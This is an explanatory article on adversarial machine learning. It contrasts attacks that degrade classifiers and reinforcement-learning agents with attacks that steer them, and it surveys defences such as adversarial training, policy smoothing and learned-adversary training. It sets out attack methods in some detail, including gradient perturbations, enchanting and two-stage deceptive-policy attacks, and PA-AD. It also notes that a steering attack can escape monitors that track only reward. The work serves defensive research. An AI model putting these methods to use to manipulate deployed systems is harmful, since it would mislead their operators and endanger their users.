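# Defences against attacks that steer a learned system and defences against attacks that degrade it

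## What is the difference between degrading a learned system and steering it?

A learned system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training, on examples or by trial and error, instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Image classifiers, game-playing agents, product recommenders and chatbots are all learned systems. Attackers can design inputs that make any of them go badly wrong. Adversarial machine learning studies how attackers do this and how designers can protect against it.

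An attack that degrades a learned system, known technically as an untargeted attack, succeeds if the system errs or performs worse in any way, such as by giving a wrong label, crashing a car, or making a useless recommendation. An attack that steers the system, known as a targeted attack, succeeds only if the system produces an output that the attacker chose. For example, the attacker may want a classifier to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, or a car to drive to a particular shop.

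### Small changes to an input

Most of the research concerns adversarial perturbations, which are small, calculated changes that an attacker adds to an input. If $x$ is an image (a long list of pixel values) and $\delta$ is the change, the classifier receives $x + \delta$. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, gives the example of a photograph of a robin, which the image classifier VGG-19 labels "robin" with 98.23% confidence. When each pixel is changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice, the classifier gives a wrong label.

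That limit of 4/255 is the attack budget, usually written $\epsilon$. The most common measure of a change's size is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the input. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attacker may alter every pixel at once, as long as no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$. A claim that a system is robust means little unless it states a budget, because an attacker with no limit could swap the photograph for a different one.

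To find a good $\delta$, the attacker borrows a tool from training. A classifier $f$ gives a probability to every possible label, and a loss function $L(f(x), y)$ turns these into a single number, low when $f$ gives label $y$ a high probability and high when it does not. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. With $y$ as the right label and $t$ as the label the attacker wants, the two attacks are:

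$$\text{untargeted:}\quad \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\quad \min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, t)$$

The same methods can degrade a system or steer it. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a slight change in each pixel, and then changes the pixels to raise the loss on the correct label, which degrades the system, or to lower the loss on a chosen label, which steers it. The fast gradient sign method, which produced the misread robin, takes a single such step. Projected gradient descent takes many steps and brings the image back within the budget after each one.

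The two formulas differ only in a sign and a label, but they describe different tasks. The untargeted attacker has to lower the probability of "robin" and does not care whether the model answers "thrush" or "tractor" instead. The targeted attacker has to raise the probability of $t$ above that of every other label. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. Guo and colleagues count any misclassification as a success for an untargeted attack, but only an output of $t$ as a success for a targeted one. The same batch of altered images can therefore have a high untargeted success rate and a low targeted one.

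### What the attacker can see

Many attackers can't compute a gradient because they don't know the model's internals. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) sort attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters.

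Lack of access slows attackers but doesn't stop them. A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient from many queries. They can also train a substitute model, attack it with white-box methods, and try the result on the real system, where it often still works. White-box attackers are rare outside the laboratory, but researchers use white-box attacks to test a defence against the worst case. For the same reason, they design adaptive attacks using knowledge of the defence they are trying to beat.

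The vocabulary is less settled for systems that act over time, and "black-box" alone does not specify how much an attacker can see. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) uses the term even for an attacker who cannot query the system and works entirely from a substitute. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2026) distinguishes black-box attackers, who see what the system observes and what it then does, from no-box attackers, who see only the observations.

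### Agents, and attacks on what they observe

A classifier answers once and is done. A reinforcement-learning agent acts again and again, and each action changes the situation it meets next. At every time step the world is in some state $s$ (the position and speed of a car, say), the agent takes an action $a$ (brake, turn left), and it receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

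$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $R$ is the reward function and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such a task, consists of the states, actions, rewards, discount factor and probabilities of moving from one state to the next.

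An attacker could interfere with this loop at several points. Xiao and colleagues separate attacks on the agent's observations, on its actions and on the dynamics of its environment: somebody might alter the images on their way from a camera to the computer, corrupt the signals to a motor, or change the surface of the road. Attacks on observations have had the most study, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave them the form that most later work uses, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each time step goes as follows:

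1. The world is in the true state $s$.
2. The attacker picks a false state $\hat{s}$ from a set $B(s)$ of permitted falsehoods, and the agent observes $\hat{s}$.
3. The agent chooses an action by its ordinary policy, as if $\hat{s}$ were true.
4. The world moves on from $s$, and the reward depends on $s$ and the action.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that finds its position by GPS. If the reading is wrong, the car may plan a route that would be good from the reported position but drives it into a wall. The error moves neither the car nor the wall. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that all the damage in this model comes through the agent's own poor choice of action, since the attacker changes neither the dynamics nor the rewards. The attacker also has more information than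 the agent, because only the attacker knows the true state.

The set $B(s)$ serves as the budget. In their main experiments, Yamabe and colleagues standardised the state variables and let $B(s)$ contain every state within 0.3 of the true one in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The attacker could therefore misreport every variable at once, each by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

In a three-state toy example from Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who misreports which state the agent is in can reduce the return of the normally optimal policy to zero. A policy that acts at random, whatever it observes, loses nothing under this attack, but it performs poorly when nobody is attacking. Clean performance, meaning how well a defended system does its own task without an attack, is therefore worth checking alongside robustness.

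Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker's choices and the agent's merge into a single pattern of behaviour. If $\nu(\hat{s} \mid s)$ is the probability that the attacker shows $\hat{s}$ when the truth is $s$, then the attacked agent behaves in the real world according to the composite policy

$$(\pi \circ \nu)(a \mid s) = \sum_{\hat{s}} \nu(\hat{s} \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid \hat{s}).$$

The attacker cannot change $\pi$, so in each state $s$ they can only trigger one of the agent's existing responses to the states in $B(s)$. Choosing these responses well is a reinforcement-learning problem in which the attacker's actions are the false observations and the reward is whatever the attacker values.

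### Lower reward, a chosen end state, or a chosen policy

The simplest goal for an attacker is to make the agent fail. In a reward-minimisation attack, the attacker chooses the $\nu$ that minimises the agent's expected return. This is what researchers usually mean by an untargeted attack on an agent, and *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it in almost those words. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, explain why the goal is lost reward instead of a wrong label. An image has a correct label, but nobody tells an agent the correct action for each moment, and many wrong actions don't reduce its reward. In the video game Pong, a mistaken move has no effect on the score while the ball is far from the paddle, but the same mistake loses the point as the ball arrives.

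Lin and colleagues built an attack that perturbs the screen only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another. In five Atari games, it cut the score as much as an attack at every step while intervening a quarter as often. Each perturbation is a targeted attack on its own, because it tries to make the agent take the action it least prefers, but the attack as a whole is untargeted because the attacker only wants a low score. Attacks on agents therefore have to be classified by what the attacker wants from the whole episode, not by the method used at one step.

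The same researchers introduced the enchanting attack, which lures an agent into a particular state, by any route, within a set number of steps. The attacker plans with a video-prediction model, which forecasts what the screen would look like after a given sequence of actions. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose forecasts come closest to the desired state, and samples again around those. The attacker then crafts a perturbation to make the agent take the first action of the best sequence, observes where the agent ends up, and plans again from there in case the perturbation failed. The agents reached the chosen states more than 70% of the time.

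A behaviour-targeted attack fixes the whole course of conduct. The attacker has a target policy $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$ in mind and wants the attacked agent to imitate it:

$$\min_{\nu}\; D(\pi \circ \nu,\; \pi_{\text{tgt}}),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two policies are. Yamabe and colleagues, whose formula this is, show that recorded demonstrations of the desired behaviour can stand in for the policy itself. The attacker can also express the goal as a reward function of their own. *The Faults in Our Pi Stars* (2018), an early survey, describes an attack of this type, in which perturbed observations push an agent trained for one reward into pursuing another that the attacker made up. The attack reward is the amount that the attacked agent earns on the attacker's task, and a good defence keeps it low. Terms vary here too: *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning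 Attacks* (2025) has "policy-forcing" as a synonym for behaviour-targeted, and puts attacks that force no specific policy under "non-behavior-targeted".

Yamabe and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is high for a quick, safe trip and very low for an accident. A reward-minimising attacker tries to cause an accident anywhere along the route, whereas Lin and colleagues' enchanting attacker would choose which obstacle the car hits. A behaviour-targeting attacker might make the car slow down at a certain crossing to create congestion in a chosen part of town, or bring it to a particular store that profits from the visit. Yamabe and colleagues' other example is a recommender system that learns from purchase histories and earns reward when users are satisfied. An attacker could degrade it by causing bad recommendations, or steer it to promote the attacker's products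 or never show a certain rival's.

In several of these cases, the attack can succeed while barely lowering the system's reward. Customers may be satisfied with the product the attacker is promoting, so an operator who monitors only the satisfaction score would see nothing wrong.

An attacker also cannot reliably get the behaviour they want by minimising reward. Yamabe and colleagues tested simulated robot arms on pairs of opposite tasks, such as closing a window and opening it. The reward for opening the window is not simply the negative of the reward for closing it, so an arm that waves about in the air can score badly at closing the window without opening it.

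A designer knows the system's reward function and can prepare for an attacker who tries to lower the reward by simulating one. In a steering attack, however, only the attacker knows the target policy. Yamabe and colleagues argue that defences which rely on the system's own reward are therefore a poor fit for steering.

### Attacks on the training data, and the official terms

The attacks described so far target a finished system. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or alters some of the data from which the system learns. Again, some attackers want to degrade the model overall, while others want to change its answers on a few chosen inputs or plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Yamabe and colleagues exclude poisoning from their threat model. The distinction between poisoning a system and attacking a finished one is less clear for agents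 that keep learning while in use. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* deals with such agents, and its attacker corrupts the rewards they see after deployment. In that paper, $\epsilon$ is the share of time steps with a corrupted reward, not the size of a perturbation.

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the security property they violate, and its "availability" and "integrity" categories correspond only partly to degrading and steering. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as a disruption of other people's timely and reliable access to the system. An integrity violation forces the system to perform badly against its intended objectives and to produce outputs that suit the attacker. For poisoned data, the two categories come close to the distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks. Vassilev and colleagues class indiscriminate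 damage to a model under availability, and targeted poisoning and backdoors under integrity.

For attacks on a finished system, the distinction between degrading and steering does not match the one between availability and integrity. Vassilev and colleagues class all evasion attacks, which alter inputs at the time of use, as integrity attacks, whether targeted or untargeted. An attacker who wants the robin mislabelled as anything at all is therefore violating integrity, and so, presumably, is one who uses false observations to minimise reward. Their availability attacks on deployed models are different, such as inputs that make a model run slowly and use far more energy than it should. The March 2025 edition is the latest listed on Vassilev and colleagues' publication page at NIST.

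## Does protection against one kind of attack imply protection against the other?

For a classifier, full protection against degrading attacks also protects against steering, because every successful steering attack causes an error. This does not hold for an agent that its designers judge by reward, because an attacker may be able to control what the agent does without reducing its reward. Both conclusions follow from the definitions alone.

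### Classifiers

Let $f(x)$ now stand for the single label that a classifier outputs for an image $x$, and let $y$ be the right label. The classifier resists all untargeted attacks on $x$ within the budget $\epsilon$ if

$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon,$$

and it resists all attacks that target the label $t$ if

$$f(x+\delta) \neq t \quad \text{for every } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

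A classifier that always outputs the correct label $y$ never outputs an attacker's wrong target $t$, so untargeted robustness also protects against attacks that target any wrong label. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019) derives a probabilistic version of this implication in formal logic. For example, if a classifier labels perturbed photographs of pandas "panda" at least 95% of the time, it can label them "gibbon" at most 5% of the time.

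The reverse implication fails. Suppose a classifier gives an image of a cat these scores and outputs the label with the highest one:

- cat: 3.0
- dog: 2.0
- truck: −1.0

Suppose a classifier gives "cat" the highest score, with "dog" 1.0 behind and "truck" 4.0 behind, and an attacker can shift the gap between any two scores by up to 1.5. The attacker can put dog ahead of cat by 0.5, but truck still trails by 2.5 after the best possible attack. The classifier is therefore robust to attacks that target "truck", and an operator who tested only those would record an attack success rate of zero. Yet the attacker can always cause an error by aiming for "dog". An untargeted attacker can choose the label with the smallest gap, which a targeted attacker can't do unless that label is already their target. If the limit were below 1.0 instead of 1.5, neither label could overtake cat.

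Designers sometimes settle for robustness to particular labels, which is the weaker property. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) describes this as a relaxed condition that suits evaluations with limited resources.

In real classifiers, too, some labels are closer to each other than others. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the classes in each dataset fall into groups whose members are easily confused. In the experiments of *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), changing a classifier's label from one kind of dog to another was easier than changing it from perfume to padlock.

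The difference may matter less for large images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, treat an image made of $n$ numbers as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, which the classifier divides into one region per label. When $n$ is large, almost all of the cube lies close to any region that fills a reasonable share of it. Let $\gamma$ be the mean squared change per number that an untargeted attacker needs, and let $V_0$ be the smallest share of the cube that any label fills. The researchers prove that an attacker can then reach any chosen label, from nearly every image, with a change of at most

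$$\gamma \left(1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi n \gamma}}\right)^2.$$

With ten labels of equal size and $\gamma = 0.0001$, this is about 6.5 times $\gamma$ for a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels, but only about 1.6 times $\gamma$ for one of 400 × 400 pixels.

The proof assumes that every label fills a fixed share of the cube and that the images of each class are not too crowded together. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the second assumption on three sets of images and found that it fails. The volume that a class occupies shrinks exponentially as the images get larger, so the matching theorem for untargeted attacks guarantees nothing at realistic perturbation sizes. The group's experiments still broadly agree with the theorem, with targeted attacks only modestly harder than untargeted ones. If that is generally true, few classifiers of large images will resist being steered to "truck"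 while being easily steered to "dog".

Because attackers search imperfectly in practice, a targeted attack can look easier than an untargeted one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states that untargeted attacks are strictly easier in theory, but that targeting each wrong label in turn sometimes works better than one untargeted search. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) therefore uses targeted searches to find any error at all.

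### Agents

The argument for classifiers depends on the attacker's target being an error. Nothing guarantees this for an agent.

A defence that stops attackers from degrading a system's performance may still let them steer it. Suppose a vehicle can take road A or road B and earns a reward of 10 on either. It normally takes road A, but an attacker who owns a shop on road B falsifies its observations so that it takes road B on every trip. The vehicle still earns 10. Even if its designers had proved that no attack within the attacker's budget could bring its return below 10, the best guarantee they could hope for, this attack would not violate the guarantee.

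A guaranteed minimum reward rules out some targets. If a third road, C, ends in a ditch and earns 0, and the designers guarantee an expected return of at least 8, no attacker can send the vehicle down road C every time. An attacker could still do so on one trip in five if the other trips earn 10 each, because $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$. A reward guarantee helps more against steering when the attacker's goal greatly reduces the victim's reward, and it doesn't help at all when the goal leaves that reward unchanged.

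Classification is a special case in which steering the system to any wrong output also lowers its reward. If a classifier earns 1 for the right label and 0 for any other, an attacker who forces a wrong label reduces the reward to 0, so a guarantee about reward also protects against steering.

Protection against steering doesn't necessarily protect against degradation. A vehicle that no attacker can force onto a particular road may still be easy to force into a ditch. A defence that held against every possible goal would cover both, since minimising the victim's reward is one such goal. For a classifier, resisting untargeted attacks is the same as resisting attacks towards every wrong label, whereas an agent that resists reward-minimisation attacks resists only one of the many goals an attacker might have.

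### Guarantees about actions

The containment returns if the designers guarantee what the agent does instead of what it earns. Suppose that in every state $s$, the agent chooses its action in the same way for every false observation $\hat{s}$ in the permitted set $B(s)$, so that $\pi(a \mid \hat{s}) = \pi(a \mid s)$. The composite policy from the previous section then becomes

$$(\pi \circ \nu)(a \mid s) = \sum_{\hat{s}} \nu(\hat{s} \mid s)\, \pi(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s).$$

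The agent behaves the same under every permitted attack $\nu$ as it would without an attacker, so nobody can steer it or lower its reward. For example, if a vehicle takes road A under every permitted false reading, the shop owner can't steer it elsewhere and no attacker can send it into the ditch.

Useful agents rarely achieve this exactly, and small lapses add up. Suppose the attacker has at most a 1% chance of changing the agent's choice at each step. Over 100 steps, the agent is guaranteed only a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of keeping to its normal course, so the attacker might divert it on as many as 63% of runs. Yamabe and colleagues prove a related bound on the attacker's gain for any target, based on how far false observations can change the agent's actions.

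Making an agent's actions stable can also worsen its performance. An agent driving near a junction may need to respond to a small change in its position, and suppressing that response makes it drive worse. The randomly acting policy in Zhang and colleagues' toy example is perfectly stable but performs poorly. The guarantee of stable actions is also stricter than necessary for a designer concerned only with reward, because it forbids harmless changes, such as a mistaken move in Pong while the ball is far away.

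### The unknown target

Yamabe and colleagues make the problem of the unknown target precise by writing down what the designer would ideally optimise. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the agent's expected return on its own task, and let $R_{\text{tgt}}$ be a reward function that is highest when the agent does exactly what the attacker wants. The designer would like to find

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda \left( \max_{\nu} J_{R_{\text{tgt}}}(\pi \circ \nu) - J_{R_{\text{tgt}}}(\pi) \right).$$

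The bracketed term is the attacker's gain, which is how much more the agent earns on the attacker's task under the worst attack than without an attack. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the designer cares about this gain compared with clean performance.

If the attacker only wants to do damage, $R_{\text{tgt}} = -R$, so the designer can measure the gain with a simulated attacker. If the attacker wants to steer the system, the designer doesn't know $R_{\text{tgt}}$ and can't compute the bracketed term.

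The designer of a classifier doesn't know the attacker's target, but can list the possible ones. *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks* (2018) counts $n(n-1)$ kinds of targeted attack on a classifier with $n$ labels, one for each pair of a true label and a false one. That makes 90 for ten labels and 999,000 for a thousand. Some of these attacks may harm users more than others, so a designer could defend against the more harmful ones first, or train for untargeted robustness to defend against all of them.

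An agent's possible behaviours are too numerous to list. On a grid of 10 × 10 squares, where an agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring square, there are more than $10^{65}$ policies, or ways to assign one action to every square. If the actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, there are infinitely many. Most of these policies would be useless to anyone, and a designer can often name a few they particularly fear, such as a recommender hiding a certain product. But an agent that resists only those is in the same position as the classifier that resists only "truck".

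### Using a target to do more damage

Attackers who only want to lower an agent's reward can also use a target policy. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this does more harm than attacking without one. They use "untargeted" unusually, to mean an attack that pushes the agent away from its normal action at a given moment, in no particular direction. Their "targeted" attack pushes it toward a chosen action or policy. The attacker wants a low return in both cases, so in the terms used so far, they are comparing ways to carry out a reward-minimisation attack.

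The argument begins with a small grid in which one square gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1. The best route and the worst route both pass through the same green square, and on both the agent has to move right from there. An attacker who disrupts the agent at every step also disrupts that move, which keeps the agent away from the −1 square. The attacker could leave the agent alone at the green square, but a second grid shows that choosing when to disrupt isn't always enough. In the second grid, the disruption can only push the agent down, and neither moving down nor continuing as normal leads to the −1 square, so the attacker has to know which way to push the agent to get it there.

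Qiaoben and colleagues turn this into a two-stage attack:

1. The attacker trains a "deceptive policy" in the same environment with the reward reversed, so that it learns to do as badly as possible.
2. At each step, the attacker uses projected gradient descent to find a false observation that makes the victim's choice of action as close as possible to the deceptive policy's choice.

Earlier targeted attacks scored an action's harm on the assumption that the victim would act normally afterwards. The two-stage attack instead assumes that the victim will keep obeying the deceptive policy, an assumption described in its paper as "optimistic". A push toward a cliff edge does little harm if the victim steps back at the next moment, but a great deal if the next push also works.

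The attack was tested on four simulated robots that learn to walk or run. The table gives each robot's average return over 50 episodes, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The middle columns show results for the stronger of two attacks that only push the agent off its normal action, and for an attacker that learned directly which false observations to give the agent.

| Robot | No attack | Best push away from the normal action | Learned attacker | Two-stage attack |
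|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,861 | 1,648 | −493 | −841 |
| Hopper | 3,290 | 1,833 | 637 | 112 |
| Walker2d | 4,491 | 902 | 880 | −30 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,102 | 1,799 | −658 | −315 |

The two-stage attack beat the undirected pushes on all four robots and the learned attacker on three. But two older targeted attacks, which made the pessimistic assumption, did less damage to Hopper and Walker2d than the undirected pushes did, so the choice of target seems to matter more than having one.

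Qiaoben and colleagues also offer a theorem that targeted attacks can produce every behaviour that untargeted ones can, and more. It is stated for "an appropriate noise level", but the proof assumes no limit on the noise or on which policies the attacker can use as targets. The theorem doesn't apply when the noise budget is tight, because the victim may then have no response that resembles the deceptive policy. They also show that the two-stage attack is stronger than any given rival that doesn't reduce the victim's return to the worst possible value, but this result requires the victim to imitate the deceptive policy almost perfectly.

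By definition, no targeted attack can lower the reward further than the best reward-minimisation attack within the same budget. The experiments show that many attackers fail to find that best attack, and that a good target helps them get closer to it. A designer who has tested an agent only against attacks without a target has therefore probably overestimated how well it holds up. However, the designer doesn't face the problem of an unknown target here, because the deceptive policy comes from the victim's own reward function and the designer can train one as easily as the attacker can.

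### Defence as a game

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes both kinds of attacker with the same mathematics. The attacker has a reward function $g(s, a, r)$, which depends on the state, the victim's action and the victim's reward. Setting $g = -r$ gives an attacker who wants to do damage. Setting $g = 1$ when the victim's action matches a target policy, and 0 otherwise, gives an attacker who wants to steer the victim towards that policy. As long as the victim's policy stays fixed, either attacker can find the best attack in time polynomial in the size of the task.

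The defender's problem is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds to it. The victim commits to a policy $\pi$. The attacker then picks a best response from $BR(\pi)$, the set of attacks that earn the most by the attacker's own measure $g$. The optimal defence is

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in BR(\pi)} V_1^{\pi,\nu},$$

where $V_1^{\pi,\nu}$ is the victim's expected return when it plays $\pi$ and the attacker plays $\nu$. If several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the victim prepares for the one that hurts it most.

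This defence can take a steering attacker into account, but it protects only the victim's reward. In the example with roads A and B, $V_1$ is 10 whatever either player does, so every policy is an optimal defence, including one that lets the shop owner send the vehicle down road B every day. The designer could change the reward to penalise trips down road B, but only if they already knew that the attacker wanted this.

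The victim also can't work out the best response without knowing $g$ and the set of manipulations open to the attacker. McMahan and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a victim knows the attacker's exact algorithm. Their approach avoids that assumption but still requires the victim to know the attacker's goal. That requirement is reasonable when the attacker wants $-r$, but much less so when the attacker wants to steer the system.

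Even with this knowledge, the optimal defence can be very hard to compute. McMahan and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, so a fast method for solving it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The problem remains NP-hard even if the designer accepts an approximate answer and considers only policies that react to the current observation.

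The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard, that of acting well when the agent sees only a limited observation $o(s)$ of each state $s$. This becomes a defence problem when the attacker is allowed exactly one false observation in each state, $o(s)$. The attacker then has no choices to make, so finding the best defence is the same as finding the best way to act on limited observations, whatever the attacker's goal. The hardness result therefore applies equally to defences against degrading and steering attacks.

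The problem becomes much easier if the attacker can tamper with the true state, the actions or the rewards, but not with what the agent observes. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, McMahan and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that works backwards from the last step and handles an attacker with any known goal.

They illustrate their method on a 10 × 10 grid, where an agent has 20 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. It earns 1 for each step it spends at its destination and loses 20 each time it enters a square of lava. Its best route earns 3 but passes through one of two unguarded areas, at the top right and bottom left, where an attacker can interfere. False observations there reduce its return to −100, and altered actions reduce it to −160. The optimal defence is a different route that runs between the two areas and still earns 3. The researchers computed this defence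 against an attacker who wanted to do damage, but it would also stop one who wanted to steer the agent from the same two areas, because neither could interfere with the agent anywhere along the new route.

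## How do defences against degradation work?

Defences against degradation prepare a system for the worst input it could receive within an attack budget. For a classifier, that is the input most likely to produce a wrong label. For an agent, some defences try to raise its lowest possible reward under attack, some try to shrink the gap between its rewards with and without an attack, and others try to keep its actions steady however an attack changes its observations.

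### Adversarial training for classifiers

In adversarial training, the designer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right labels for the attacked images. If $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, the aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the untargeted attack on an image $x$ with the right label $y$. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the model learns from the attacked images. For each batch of images, the designer does the following:

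1. Hold the parameters fixed and use projected gradient descent to find a change to each image that raises the loss on its right label.
2. Hold the changed images fixed and adjust the parameters to lower the loss on them.

The designer computes new attacks for every batch, so the attacks stay matched to the model as it changes. With ten attack steps per image, training takes about eleven times as many gradient computations as usual. This training doesn't prove that the model is robust, because projected gradient descent may miss the most damaging change to an image.

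The designer has to fix the budget in advance but doesn't have to guess which label an attacker wants.

### Why agents need more than this

Early attempts to train agents in the same way went badly. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and attacked their observations during training. When trained without attacks, a one-legged robot called Hopper earned a reward of about 3,168 when nobody attacked it and 733 under the strongest of five attacks. When trained with attacks at half of the steps, it earned only 174 and 42 in the same two tests. With attacks at every step, it barely learned anything, earning 6 and 4.

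In a follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) blame the weak attacks that such training used. They trace an agent's vulnerability both to its neural network, whose output can jump when its input barely changes, and to the policy itself. To isolate the policy, they used a small grid and an agent with no neural network, only a table of the best move from each square. An attacker who could misreport the agent's position by one square repeatedly led it into the same trap.

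Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, illustrate the same problem with an agent that can take two routes home. Both are safe without interference, but one passes close to a bomb. A steadier network makes the agent less likely to take a wrong step near the bomb, but a single wrong step is still fatal. An agent that has learned to expect interference takes the other route.

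### Smoothing the policy

SA-PPO, the defence that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, works on the network. It is a form of policy smoothing, which trains an agent so that its choice of action changes little when its observation changes slightly. Its justification is a bound on how much return an attacker can take away. Let $V_\pi(s)$ be the agent's expected return from state $s$ without an attack, and $V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)$ its return under the strongest attack $\nu^*$. Zhang and colleagues prove that

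$$\max_{s}\left[V_\pi(s) - V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)\right] \;\le\; \alpha\, \max_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big).$$

The total variation distance, $D_{\text{TV}}$, is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability the agent gives to any set of actions. It is 0 if the agent behaves identically in both cases and 1 if no action is possible in both. The constant is $\alpha = 2\left[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]R_{\max}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest possible reward.

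The bound is too loose to serve as a practical guarantee. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is about 19,800, although no attack could reduce the agent's return by more than 200. The bound is therefore uninformative unless false observations shift the action probabilities by less than about 1%, but the designer can still use it as a quantity to minimise.

A PPO robot typically draws its action from a bell curve with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed spread $\Sigma$. SA-PPO adds this penalty to the usual training objective:

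$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big).$$

For each state the agent visits, the penalty measures how far the most disruptive false observation would move the agent's average action, relative to the spread of its actions.

The gradient of the penalty is zero at the true state, so an ordinary gradient search for that false observation would never move away from it. One solution is to add random noise to the search. The other is convex relaxation, which replaces each non-linear unit of the network with upper and lower bounds that are easy to compute, and carries them through the layers. This gives an upper bound on how far any permitted false observation could move the action, and training reduces that bound.

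SA-PPO worked especially well on Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 state variables. With the noisy search, it raised the return under the strongest attack from 884 to 6,074, and clean performance from 5,271 to 6,624. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the later study found that SA-PPO raised the return under attack from −660 to 3,028 but cut clean performance from 7,117 to 3,632.

The designer needs to know $B(s)$, the set of false observations the attacker can present. The penalty does not depend on the attacker's goal, so defences against steering also build on smoothing.

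### Training against a learned attacker

To deal with weaknesses in the policy, the 2021 study introduced ATLA, short for alternating training with learned adversaries. The attacker is itself a reinforcement-learning agent, which receives $-r$ whenever the victim receives $r$. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the agent fixed and train the attacker to lower its reward.
2. Hold the attacker fixed and train the agent on the false observations.

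While the attacker is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable problem, in which it can't tell the true state from a single observation but may be able to infer it from a series of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the agent a network with memory. On their small grid, a policy with only eight memory states almost eliminated the attack's effect.

ATLA works best when combined with smoothing. On Ant, a four-legged robot with 111 state variables, ATLA with memory scored 716 under the strongest of six types of attack, while SA-PPO scored 2,511. A version with both memory and SA-PPO's smoothing penalty scored 3,765. Without an attack, it scored 5,359, close to an undefended robot's 5,687.

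The learned attacker works poorly when observations are images, because it has to choose a value for every pixel. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tested such an attacker on an undefended Pong agent, which still scored 20 out of 21. The paper's own attack, PA-AD, reduced the score to −21, the lowest possible, with the same budget and number of training steps.

PA-AD divides the attacker into two parts. A "director" learns by reinforcement which way to push the agent's choice of action at each moment. An "actor", which does no learning, then uses the agent's gradients to find the permitted false observation that pushes that choice furthest in that direction. The director has far less to learn than an attacker that learns to change the pixels directly, because an Atari game has at most 18 actions but its screen has thousands of pixels. Sun and colleagues prove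 that if the director learns perfectly and the actor solves its problem exactly, the result is the strongest possible attack.

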